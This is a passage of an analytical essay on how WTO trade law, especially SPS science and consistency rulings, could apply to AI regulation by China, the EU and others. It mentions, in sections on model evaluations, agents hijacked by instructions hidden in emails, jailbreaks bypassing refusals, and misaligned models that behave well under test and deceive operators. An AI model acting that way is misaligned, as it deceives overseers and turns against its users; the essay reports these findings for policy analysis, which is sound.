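Regan (2002), in *Regulatory Purpose and "Like Products" in Article III:4 of the GATT*, argued that the treaty requires judges to consider purpose, because Article III opens with the principle that governments should not use regulation to protect domestic production. On this view, judges can infer purpose from objective evidence, much as national courts do, without knowing what individual lawmakers thought. The objection is that purpose is a weak basis for a ruling. A legislature has hundreds of members with different motives, governments resent accusations of bad faith, and officials will choose their words carefully if they know those words will become evidence.

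Motives are usually mixed. A minister may want safer AI models and also welcome the extra orders for domestic developers. Tribunals examine the features of the measure that hurt foreign firms rather than weighing one motive against the other. If safety explains all of those features, the measure can survive even if the domestic industry lobbied for it. If safety explains a ban but not an exemption from it, the government can usually keep the ban by ending the exemption or extending it to everyone. The TBT Agreement's third step sets a strict standard for such mixed cases by requiring the harm to imports to stem "exclusively" from the legitimate distinction.

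This method will miss some disguised protectionism. Suppose a government adopts an even-handed licensing rule for AI models only because a domestic developer that already meets it asked for one. The government would not have adopted the rule if the firms it burdens had been domestic. But the rule has no odd exemption or suspicious threshold from which a tribunal could infer this protectionist motive.

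### China's filing regime

Since August 2023 China has required providers to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules do not cover research or companies' internal use. Under guidance that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024, a provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The guidance's list of risks began with content that violates "core socialist values" and also included privacy breaches and discrimination.

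On paper, the regime treats everyone alike, and Chinese developers had filed more than 300 services by spring 2025. A tribunal would probably find foreign and Chinese chatbots to be "like services", since they do the same jobs. A complainant could point to the absence of the leading American chatbots. Their absence is weak evidence of discrimination because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, though one reason may be that they expected a refusal. It would be stronger evidence if a foreign provider passed the same tests as a Chinese one but waited much longer for approval.

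China's political aims would not be enough to condemn the regime. In a dispute over foreign books and films that ended in 2009, the United States did not contest China's right to review their content. China lost because it reserved importing for state-owned companies and could not show that content review required this.

The 2024 guidance looks more suspicious where it required a company building a service on another developer's model to choose one that the developer had already filed. A Chinese start-up that adapted a foreign open-weight model could therefore breach the guidance even if its finished service passed every content test. Chinese developers had a commercial reason to file, but a foreign developer that only published its weights had little. To justify the rule, China would have to say which risks it addressed that tests of the finished service missed. It might be able to do so,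 because a model can contain harmful behaviour that testing does not reveal.

The Chinese authorities also warn people about foreign models. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence service, has cautioned users against third parties that sell access to American models, citing weak encryption and sellers who keep customers' data or substitute a different model from the one they advertise. The concern has a basis, because in May 2026 Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab documented a large trade in cut-price access to Anthropic's Claude models, some of it at a tenth of the official price. But a reseller of Chinese models could misuse data in the same way. If the ministry warned only about resellers of American models, the data risk alone would not explain why it singled them out. However, Chinese users have less need of resellers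 for Chinese models, which they can buy directly.

### The EU's "high-risk suppliers"

The EU's draft revision of its Cybersecurity Act is more openly about origin. The European Commission proposed it in January 2026, mainly to address telecommunications equipment, but it could also affect AI. It covers "key ICT assets", which Hogan Lovells, a law firm, describes as components, systems or services whose failure or manipulation could significantly affect one of 18 critical sectors. A hosted model that helps run an electricity grid might become a key ICT asset.

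CMS, another law firm, explains that under the original draft the Commission could designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern, and would then generally list suppliers linked to it as high-risk. The criteria are mainly "non-technical": they concern foreign influence and dependence more than flaws in code or hardware. Inside Privacy's examples include laws that make companies report software vulnerabilities early to their government, a lack of effective judicial oversight, and credible signs that hackers operate from the country. A supplier could escape only with clear evidence that it had dealt with these risks and that the country could not exert undue influence. Mobile networks would have up to 36 months to remove a listed supplier's components from their key functions.

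Kanth (2026) reports in *WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act* that China criticised the draft act at a meeting of the WTO's services council on 2–4 June 2026. China called the measures industrial protectionism in disguise and said they would arbitrarily exclude companies from certain countries. It cited EU commitments on data processing, database services and computer repair, and claimed breaches of market access, national treatment and the duty not to favour one foreign country over another. It also objected to limits on sending key data to a designated country or processing data remotely from one.

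The European Commission argues in its explanatory text, *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), that testing products is not enough. It points out that many companies across the EU depend on the same suppliers and that serious incidents spread across borders. It adds that differing national rules leave some countries more exposed and split the EU's market. The Commission also promises to assess the economic impact before it decides on restrictions. Its concern about foreign influence has some merit, since a router or an AI service can pass every test today and receive a harmful update next year on a foreign government's orders.

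That argument makes it hard to call the products unlike. Carcinogenicity was a property of asbestos, whereas a non-technical risk lies in the supplier's relationship with its government. Two routers that do the same job would probably count as like products, unless the EU could show that buyers treat them differently because of who makes them.

The second step is easier for China. Under the proposal, a company established in the EU and owned and controlled by EU nationals can never be a high-risk supplier. This exemption is central to a legal opinion that Geraldo Vidigal, a trade lawyer in Amsterdam, wrote at a law firm's request and delivered in September 2026 (summarised in Amsterdam Center for International Law, 2026). Vidigal argues that buyers would favour EU suppliers even before the Commission listed anyone, because only foreign equipment carries the risk of forced removal. Vidigal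 concludes that the proposal would breach several WTO agreements.

The EU's best defence is that its exemption follows from its aim. If the danger is that a foreign government will give a supplier orders, a company beyond that government's reach is safer. The exemption fits that aim less well when an EU-owned company writes its software or makes its parts in the country of concern, because the authorities there can put pressure on its local staff. The draft's limits on data transfers and remote processing may partly address this. The presumption against every supplier from a designated country also resembles the approach in the shrimp case, in which American officials judged the country and ignored how each boat fished. An adviser to the EU's top court raised a similar objection in March 2026 in an Estonian case about Huawei equipment. According to CMS, she wrote that general suspicion was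 not enough and that authorities must assess what the equipment does and where it sits in the network.

The EU may also invoke the treaties' security exceptions. By July 2026, several member states were questioning whether the EU had the power to adopt such rules at all (Jones Day, *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*, 2026). At the end of November, they reportedly removed from the draft the plan to designate countries because they feared Chinese retaliation (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). Regulators could still ban equipment from individual companies, and would consider the risks from non-EU countries when assessing whole sectors (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, 2026). The European Parliament, which shares the power to legislate, must also agree to the text.

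Judging companies one by one would answer part of the shrimp objection if regulators examined each supplier's conduct and gave reasons. It could also make discrimination harder to detect. The original draft would have required the Commission to name a country and defend the choice. If regulators now exclude the same Chinese companies and no others, a complainant will have to reconstruct the pattern from individual decisions, some of which may rest on secret intelligence.

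### Small domestic rivals

These tests compare foreign firms with domestic ones, so a small domestic developer has no claim under them. A government can adopt safety rules that entrench its largest developers without breaching WTO non-discrimination rules, provided that foreign firms as a group fare no worse than domestic firms.

Critics accuse the leading American AI companies of seeking such rules. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that urged slower development and asked the US government to mediate or grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Nine days later, OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, replied that the calls looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme to let dominant companies write everyone's safety standards (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety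 Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are also reportedly planning a standards body, which others fear will shut out open-source developers.

The companies answer that the danger is real and that the rules they favour spare small firms. In October 2025, Amodei responded to a similar accusation by pointing out that a Californian safety law Anthropic supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. More recently, it has argued that common international standards would make safety evaluations less fragmented. The senators behind a bill to let AI companies share information about threats say it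 leaves the law against price-fixing intact.

An exemption for small firms is good evidence against the claim that a rule targets start-ups. It is weaker evidence that the rule doesn't disadvantage a challenger about to cross the threshold, especially if the standard reflects procedures incumbents already have. Gomez also has a commercial interest in the argument, because Cohere competes with the companies he criticizes. Cohere is Canadian, so Canada could in principle bring a WTO case if American rules put Canadian developers as a group at a disadvantage. An American company of the same size would have to turn to antitrust law or Congress.

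## Scientific basis: risk assessment and action under uncertainty

A government can apply the same rules to domestic and foreign firms and still protect its own, if the rules target a danger that hardly exists. The SPS Agreement guards against this by requiring scientific evidence. No AI restriction has to meet that requirement, but the rulings on it are the fullest guide in trade law to what counts as evidence of a risk. They also cover what a government may do while it has little evidence.

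### What the SPS Agreement requires

Article 2.2 forbids governments from maintaining a health measure "without sufficient scientific evidence", except for the provisional measures that Article 5.7 allows. Article 5.1 makes this duty more concrete by requiring governments to base their measures on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances". Under Article 5.2, assessors must take into account factors including the available scientific evidence, production processes, inspection and testing methods, and ecological conditions.

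Annex A defines two kinds of risk assessment. For a pest or disease, the assessors must evaluate the "likelihood" that it will enter the country, establish itself or spread, along with the biological and economic consequences. They must do this for each measure the government might apply. For additives, toxins and similar hazards in food, they need only evaluate the "potential" for harm to health. Tribunals read likelihood as probability and potential as possibility, so the food standard is easier to meet.

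### The hormones ruling

Cattle gain weight faster on certain hormones. By 1988 the EU had banned meat from cattle given any of six of these hormones for growth, three natural (including oestradiol and testosterone) and three synthetic. The ban covered both European and imported meat but allowed veterinary treatment with hormones. The United States and Canada challenged it, and the EU lost its appeal in the WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998).

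The EU lost even though the Appellate Body rejected much of the panel's strict reading of the agreement. It held that a risk assessment does not have to show a minimum level of risk, and that a government may rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation. The panel had also required proof that European officials took the studies into account when they adopted or kept the ban. The Appellate Body dropped this requirement because "based on" describes an objective relationship between a measure and the evidence. It also held that assessors could consider risks "in the real world where people live and work and die" as well as those found in a laboratory.

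The measure still had to have a rational relationship to the risk assessment, meaning that the assessment's results must reasonably support the measure. Most of the EU's studies of these hormones as growth promoters concluded that they were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice, which did not support a ban. The EU therefore relied heavily on 1987 monographs from the International Agency for Research on Cancer and on articles by individual scientists. These showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but they dealt with whole categories of hormones, or with the hormones in general, and did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. The WTO Appellate Body found them relevant but not specific enough.

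Dr Lucier, a scientist advising the panel, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens. The Appellate Body noted that this rate could mean up to 371 cancers in an EU of 371 million people. But it gave the estimate little weight because Lucier had not studied residues in meat, and his opinion alone could not overturn the studies that had examined them.

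The EU also argued that some farmers would misuse the hormones and that inspectors would not catch them. The panel had excluded this kind of danger from risk assessment. The Appellate Body disagreed, but found that the EU had pointed to the danger without assessing it. The one systematic study in the record set out a theoretical framework and did not investigate actual practice on farms or at the border. This part of the ruling matters a good deal for AI because many of the feared harms come from misuse.

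There was almost no evidence on one of the synthetic hormones, melengestrol acetate. The United States and Canada had material on the hormone but declined to submit it, calling it proprietary and confidential. The EU argued that research on progesterone and its relatives was relevant because the hormone mimics progesterone. It lost on this hormone too, because nothing in the record showed how closely the substances resembled each other. A government that regulates a product can therefore lose a case because it lacks data that only the other side holds. AI regulators often lack such data, since developers keep many of their test results private.

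In the ruling, the WTO Appellate Body observed that governments usually follow mainstream scientific opinion, but that a responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent view from "qualified and respected sources". It considered this especially reasonable where the risk is life-threatening and appears imminent.

Neven and Weiler (2006) point out in *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples* that the SPS Agreement restricts measures even when they are not protectionist. The EU's failure therefore shows only that its stated reason did not support the ban. The real reason may have been protectionism, public anxiety or inertia.

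### Possibility is not likelihood

In 1975 Australia banned imports of uncooked salmon to protect its fish from foreign diseases. When Canada asked for access, Australian officials produced a draft risk analysis in 1995 and a final report in 1996, which covered 24 diseases and recommended keeping the ban. Canada challenged the ban at the WTO and won before the Appellate Body in *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (1998).

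Because the concern was disease, Australia had to assess likelihood. The first step was to identify the diseases and their potential consequences, which its report did. The second was to estimate how likely the diseases were to arrive and spread, but here the report often offered only general statements that harm was possible. One expert told the panel that the 1995 draft had been more useful because it evaluated the data and concluded that the risk was negligible. The final version gave more weight to unknowns. The third step was to compare the measures Australia might take, and the report listed many precautions without properly assessing how far each would reduce the overall risk.

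The WTO Appellate Body rejected the panel's assumption that "some" evaluation of likelihood was enough, and added that unknowns do not excuse a government from making the assessment. It allowed assessors to express likelihood in words instead of numbers, and it confirmed that a government may choose zero risk as its level of protection. Australia could therefore refuse even a tiny risk of fish disease, but it first had to establish that the risk existed and say how likely it was.

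Many official warnings about AI would fail this test as they stand. For example, "This model could help terrorists build a weapon" states only a possibility. It may be true and a good reason to investigate, but it is equally true of a chemistry textbook.

### How far judges may second-guess scientists

After losing the hormones case, the EU commissioned 17 studies. In 2003 it adopted a new law that banned oestradiol permanently and the other five hormones provisionally. The United States and Canada kept up their retaliation, the EU complained, and a panel found the new science inadequate. In 2008 the WTO Appellate Body overturned that finding in *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute*.

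The panel wrongly decided for itself what the best science was. It had questioned six scientists individually, summarised their answers, and sided with the majority or with whoever seemed most specific and best supported. According to the Appellate Body, a panel must review the government's risk assessment, not carry out its own. It should first identify the scientific basis of the measure and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source. It should then ask whether the reasoning is coherent, the evidence supports the conclusions, and the conclusions justify the measure. Experts can help with this, but the panel should not ask them whether they would have reached the same result.

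The evidence on oestradiol illustrates the difference. Three of the experts agreed that residues in meat posed no appreciable risk of cancer. The Appellate Body held that this was not for the panel or its experts to decide. One of the three, Dr Guttenplan, had also said that the evidence of actual harm was weak but that the potential for harm "seems reasonable". Since the EU was entitled to rely on a minority view, the panel should have explained why his answer did not support the EU's case. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the new ban was lawful, because the facts were too contested and the panel's analysis was too flawed.

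This standard gives governments considerable freedom, but they can still lose cases under it, as Australia did in 2010 over apples from New Zealand. In a statement to the WTO, which the University of Reading (2010) reproduces, New Zealand said that 16 Australian measures lacked a proper risk assessment and sufficient scientific evidence.

A minority view must also be rigorous enough in its methods to count as legitimate science by the standards of its own field. That condition is harder to apply to AI than to toxicology, where researchers have largely settled how to run an animal study. AI researchers still disagree about how to measure what a model can do, and security engineers, biologists and machine-learning researchers may each regard their own field as the relevant one. A government can usually find a qualified scientist to support its position, whether it wants to restrict AI or do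 nothing.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Article 5.7 covers cases where there is insufficient evidence for a risk assessment. The WTO Appellate Body set out the conditions for using it in 1999, in a dispute over Japanese rules against the codling moth, a fruit pest. Japan admitted American fruit only after treatment that killed the moth, and it required the treatment to be tested separately on each variety of a fruit. Japan could not show that the differences between varieties mattered, so the testing requirement violated Article 2.2. Japan then argued that the requirement was provisional under Article 5.7.

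Under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, a provisional measure must meet four conditions. Relevant scientific evidence must be insufficient, and the government must base the measure on the pertinent information it does have. After adopting the measure, it must seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment, and it must review the measure within a reasonable time. A government that fails any one of these conditions loses the article's protection. Japan failed the last two. The Appellate Body required Japan only to seek information, not to find an answer, but the information had to bear on the risk in question. Japan had not examined whether varieties differed in ways that affected the treatment, though about four years had passed since the agreement took effect and the research would have been fairly easy.

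Four years later Japan lost another case, over its measures against fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. It had set conditions on imports of American apples, such as disease-free orchards, buffer zones and repeated inspections. The panel found that ripe, healthy-looking apples were unlikely to carry the disease, and that even infected fruit was unlikely to pass it on to Japanese trees. The WTO Appellate Body upheld the panel's conclusion that the conditions were clearly disproportionate to a negligible risk.

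As a fallback, Japan argued that some uncertainty always remained, however many studies scientists did, and that Article 5.7 should cover this "unresolved uncertainty". The Appellate Body answered that scientific uncertainty is not the same as insufficient evidence. Evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, whether quantitative or qualitative. An assessment of fire blight was possible because there were 200 years of study and practical experience to draw on, and the experts were increasingly confident in the evidence. Article 5.7 can still apply, however, when a great deal of research has not produced reliable results.

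In its 2008 hormones ruling, the WTO Appellate Body held that controversy among scientists does not make evidence insufficient, because a government can often complete a risk assessment while experts disagree. The panel in that case had required a "critical mass" of new evidence before a well-studied subject could become uncertain again, which the Appellate Body thought too strict. A government may act provisionally when a qualified and respected view casts doubt on whether the existing evidence supports the conclusions drawn about risk, but it still needs some evidence that the risk may exist.

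Mercurio and Shao (2010) conclude in *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making* that the tribunals have balanced governments' freedom to take precautions against their duties to other members, though unevenly from ruling to ruling. This seems a fair description. A regulator reading these cases can be reasonably sure that it must keep researching, but much less sure when its evidence is poor enough to count as insufficient.

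### Testing Kimi K3

A risk assessment for an AI model would have to start by specifying a particular harm. If the worry is that a chatbot sends users' data abroad, the evidence is mostly legal and technical: where the provider stores the data, who can demand it, and whether anyone has done so. If the worry is misuse, regulators can use safety evaluations, some of which government institutes now run.

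One of the most detailed risk assessments covers Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether the model could carry out cyberattacks and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

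Their first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. A model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

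| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 57% (Claude Mythos Preview, in a separate CAISI test) |
| Tasks reaching arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 runs |

K3 was therefore well behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2, the previous month's strongest open-weight model. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average. CAISI had earlier scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so small gaps in scores deserve little weight.

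The single complete attack is the hardest result to interpret. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But this assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, as in the simulation. UK AISI and CAISI point out that the network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a route deliberately built for the attack. They conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

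The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks during the tests. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. To establish that, an assessor would have to test all the models as the public receives them and measure how easily users can get round the American safeguards.

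### What other evaluations add

CAISI ran some tests of that kind on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards. But it never refused when testers simply set it to work on ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI cautions that refusals offer limited protection in any open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards. This risk comes from releasing the weights, so an American open-weight model would share it.

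Another danger is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent that reads it act against its own user. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on the most secure model tested from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later. No publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it, but attacks that CAISI's automated system developed for each model succeeded sooner against it than against American closed models.

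That difference would matter a lot under the hormones ruling. Findings about DeepSeek's 2025 models are evidence about those models, much as the cancer monographs were evidence about hormones in general. A government that banned all Chinese models based on the DeepSeek tests would have to explain why the tests also applied to GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found more robust. Evaluations also go out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, but K3 had overtaken it by late July.

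The DeepSeek evaluation also mixed security with commerce. CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, reported that one American model performed similarly to DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less to use. It also tracked the spread of Chinese models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". An exporter of Chinese AI would quote these remarks as proof of a protectionist motive. The remarks do not make the hijacking results wrong, and a tribunal following the hormones ruling would look at the results rather than the press release. But the price comparison could not support a safety restriction, and an assessor relying on the tests would want them repeated by someone without a stake in American sales.

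### From capability to harm

These evaluations mainly measure what a model can do or how easily someone can misuse it. A risk assessment must also consider what is likely to happen. For a model to add to the harm from cyberattacks, an attacker must obtain it, choose it over other tools and find a victim whose defences it can beat. The attack must then do damage that would not have happened without the model. UK AISI and CAISI measured one part of this sequence, under conditions that favoured the attacker.

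The last part is the hardest to estimate. If K3 disappeared, some attackers would switch to GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and others would use stolen access to a stronger American model. Restricting K3 would therefore prevent only the additional harm attackers could do with it compared with the next best tool. Defenders also use capable models to find and fix flaws, and a restriction could take a cheap one away from them.

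Whether the K3 evaluation would count as a risk assessment depends on which of Annex A's definitions a tribunal borrowed. Under the food standard, the evaluation goes some way towards showing a potential for harm, because it is specific to the model and to one kind of danger. It would fall short under the standard for pests and diseases, because it doesn't estimate how likely attacks are, how much damage they would do, or how different restrictions would change either. These gaps are not a fault in the institutes' work, which they described as a preliminary assessment of cyber capabilities, but a government that wanted to base a restriction on it would have to supply the missing analysis.

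The pest standard seems the better model for open weights because, like pests, they can spread until no one can recall them. A hosted chatbot is more like a food additive, because the provider can still withdraw it. But on this comparison, a restriction on releasing open weights would have to meet the more demanding standard of evidence, even though the release is irreversible and waiting for proof is therefore most dangerous. A government would want to use Article 5.7 in such a case.

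### Misalignment and catastrophic risk

Cyber capability is comparatively easy to test, because an attack on a simulated network either works or does not. Misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, is harder to test for because a capable misaligned model might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Some researchers fear that such models could eventually cause a catastrophe, while others consider the risk remote.

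If a model can recognise tests and behave well during them, a clean result is weak evidence that it is safe. A bad result is more informative, but it shows only how the model behaved in that test, not how likely a catastrophe is.

In SPS terms, a government could argue from this that the evidence is insufficient, because nobody can yet carry out an adequate assessment. Japan's situation with fire blight was different, because plentiful and reliable evidence pointed to a negligible risk.

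The exporting country could reasonably reply that, in the hormones case, the Appellate Body excluded from risk assessment the theoretical uncertainty that remains because science can never prove a substance harmless. If no available test could reveal misalignment, then no test could clear a model of it either, and a provisional ban might never end. To answer this, the restricting government would need some positive evidence of risk, such as models deceiving their operators in experiments. It would also need to say what research it was pursuing and what result would lead it to relax the restriction.

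A restriction based on doubts about whether evaluators can detect misalignment would have a further problem if it covered only foreign models, because those doubts apply to models from every country. A government might have a case against a foreign developer that refused outside evaluators the access that domestic developers gave them. But the example of the confidential hormone data suggests that a refusal does not count as evidence of danger. At most, it helps explain why the evidence is insufficient, which is a reason to adopt a provisional measure and keep asking for access.

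### Does precaution license protection?

In the hormones case, the EU argued that precaution had become a general principle of international law. The United States called it an approach, not a principle, while Canada thought it might become a principle in time. The WTO Appellate Body declined to settle the matter, but held that precaution does not override the duty to assess risks. It added that panels should remember that responsible governments commonly act with prudence when harm could be irreversible.

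The main argument for regulating AI early is that wrongly permitting a model can do more harm than wrongly delaying it. If a government delays a model that turns out to be safe, users lose some months of benefit. If it permits the release of dangerous weights, it cannot take them back. When the second mistake is much worse, it can be sensible to restrict a model that will probably prove harmless. Evidence also tends to arrive late, because evaluators often need weeks to test a model and attackers may take longer to discover what it can do.

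Critics of precaution reply that the same argument would justify almost any restriction. Every new product carries some unknown risk, and a domestic industry that wants protection can always find one to emphasise. Foreign firms bear much of the cost of delay, so the government has little reason to resolve the uncertainty. Delay may also do more harm than it appears to, because it can leave hospitals or security teams without a useful tool and customers dependent on a few domestic suppliers.

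Article 5.7 is a compromise between these positions. It lets a government act first, but requires it to keep looking for evidence and to reconsider. A government that honestly fears a model has a reason to learn more about it, while one that is protecting an industry may prefer not to know. A government's actions in the year after it adopts a restriction can therefore be better evidence of its motive than its earlier statements. This evidence is imperfect, because an insincere government can commission a slow study and an honest one may lack the staff to do any. The remedy is also odd, because if a government has neglected the research, ordering it to do the research might make more sense than condemning a restriction that could turn out to be justified.

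In *Domestic Regulation, Sovereignty, and Scientific Evidence Requirements* (2002), Sykes doubted that any scientific test could separate honest regulation from protectionism without taking away governments' right to choose their own level of protection. He argued that if tribunals demand convincing evidence, they will strike down honest rules by governments that prefer to be careful when little is known. If tribunals instead defer to governments about what the evidence means, the test constrains almost nothing, since a government can nearly always produce some scientific support.

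Howse had defended the requirements two years earlier, in *Democracy, Science, and Free Trade*. He accepted that citizens may reasonably want more protection than experts recommend. In his view, the SPS Agreement lets them insist on it but requires their government to set out its evidence and reasoning publicly, which can improve democratic debate about risk without dictating the outcome. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* likewise defends the Appellate Body against its academic critics and describes its handling of SPS disputes as rather sensitive.

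The cases offer some support to both sides. Governments lost over hormones, salmon, codling moth and fire blight because of fairly basic failures. The EU had not assessed the misuse it feared, Australia had not estimated likelihood, and Japan had not researched the differences it relied on. These losses might suggest that the test makes caution too hard to defend, but each government could have chosen the same level of protection and done the missing assessment or research. The 2008 ruling moved the law towards the deferential side of Sykes's dilemma, yet Australia still lost over apples two years later.

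For AI, Howse's defence works best where evaluators can test the harm directly. If governments had to give coherent reasons, a tribunal could identify one that had banned a company's model based on tests of another company's, or had claimed a risk of cyberattacks without ever testing for it. Sykes's objection is much stronger for catastrophic misalignment. Qualified researchers disagree widely about how likely it is, and current methods cannot settle the disagreement, so a government could find respectable scientific support for anything from a reporting duty to a complete ban. A tribunal would then learn little from the science and would have to check whether the government was equally cautious about its own developers.

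## Consistency: are comparable risks treated alike

Under Article 5.5 of the SPS Agreement, a tribunal compares a government's caution about one risk with its caution about similar risks. This helps where the science is unsettled, because a government that fears a danger from one source should usually fear the same danger from another, even if nobody knows how large it is. The comparison also covers more products than the discrimination rules, which first require that the products compete for the same customers. A tribunal can compare salmon fillets with aquarium fish, for example, because they can carry the same disease even though they don't compete.

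### What a complainant must prove

Article 5.5 tells governments to avoid "arbitrary or unjustifiable distinctions" in their levels of protection if those distinctions "result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on international trade". In the 1998 hormones ruling, the WTO Appellate Body drew three elements from this sentence. A complainant must prove all of them:

1. The government has set different levels of protection in different but comparable situations.
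2. The differences are arbitrary or unjustifiable.
3. The measure results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

Article 5.5 names consistency as an objective, but the Appellate Body held that it creates no legal duty to be consistent. Governments often set levels of protection one at a time, as risks come to their attention, so some inconsistency is normal. The article also requires the members' SPS committee to consider, when it writes guidelines on consistency, that people take some health risks voluntarily. A government that lets adults eat raw oysters could therefore argue that it may be stricter about a contaminant nobody chooses to eat.

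Two situations are comparable if they share a relevant element. In the salmon case, the WTO Appellate Body held that it is enough for either the disease or its biological and economic consequences to match. It rejected Australia's argument that both must match because a risk assessment has to cover both. It also held that a single shared disease is enough, even if the government worries about many others. A complainant can therefore easily find a comparable situation, but it is harder to show that the difference in treatment has no good reason and disguises a trade restriction.

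### Salmon, bait and aquarium fish

While Australia banned uncooked salmon, it admitted whole frozen herring for use as bait and live ornamental fish for aquariums. Canada pointed to these imports and to uncooked fish, such as cod and haddock, that Australia allowed in for people to eat. The panel found that all of them shared disease risks with salmon. It concentrated on the bait and ornamental fish because studies and expert opinions suggested that they were at least as dangerous as salmon. This makes sense because anglers put bait directly into the water, whereas salmon sold as food would reach it only through waste.

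Australia had described its level of protection for salmon as "very conservative", meaning that it wanted the risk to be very low but not zero. It accepted more risk from bait and ornamental fish and could not justify the difference. To decide whether this was a disguised restriction, the panel relied on three "warning signals" and three additional factors, which the Appellate Body reviewed one at a time.

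| What the panel relied on | What the Appellate Body decided |
|---|---|
| Warning signal: the difference in protection was arbitrary | Kept, as a signal and not as proof |
| Warning signal: the difference was large, since Australia banned salmon and admitted the other fish | Kept as a separate signal |
| Warning signal: the ban had no proper risk assessment behind it | Kept, as a "strong indication" that the ban was not really about health |
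| Additional factor: Australia discriminated between salmon and the other fish | Struck out, because it repeated the point about arbitrariness |
| Additional factor: the 1995 draft report recommended admitting salmon under conditions, and the 1996 final report recommended keeping the ban, with no explanation for the change | Kept |
| Additional factor: Australia did not seem to control the movement of salmon inside the country as strictly | Kept, but with little weight |

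The Appellate Body found that the remaining points together showed a disguised restriction on trade. The panel had considered several of them insufficient alone, including the unexplained change of recommendation, which it suggested "might well have been inspired by domestic pressures" to protect Australian salmon producers.

Those producers did not exist when the ban began. According to the panel report, Australia introduced the ban in 1975, mainly to protect trout that people fished for sport. Tasmania began producing Atlantic salmon commercially in 1986–87, with about 20 tons, and was producing 6,192 tons by 1994–95. Australia complained to the WTO Appellate Body that the panel had misunderstood why it adopted the ban. The Appellate Body replied that the reasons from 1975 were irrelevant to what had changed between the draft and the final report. A restriction can therefore start out honest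 and become protectionist once an industry benefits from it.

Australia also objected that the panel was counting the same failing several times. This is partly fair, because any government that bans one thing, tolerates something equally risky and neglects its risk assessment will show all three warning signals, whether it is protecting an industry or just badly organised. The reversal is better evidence of motive, because officials changed their minds without explaining what persuaded them.

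### Why the hormone ban passed

In the hormones case, the panel compared the EU's ban on growth hormones with its treatment of several other substances, including hormones that occur naturally in food. The EU set no limit on these natural hormones, though eggs and broccoli can contain more of them than meat from treated cattle does. The panel thought the difference in treatment was arbitrary. The Appellate Body called the comparison an absurdity, because the EU would have had to intervene massively in nature and in people's ordinary diets to treat the two alike.

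The Appellate Body also accepted that the EU could allow the same hormones as veterinary treatment. Vets treated individual sick animals occasionally, or whole herds about once a year for breeding, whereas farmers who used hormones for growth gave them continuously to whole herds. EU law also reduced the danger of abuse by requiring a vet to give or supervise the treatment, record it and observe a waiting period before slaughter.

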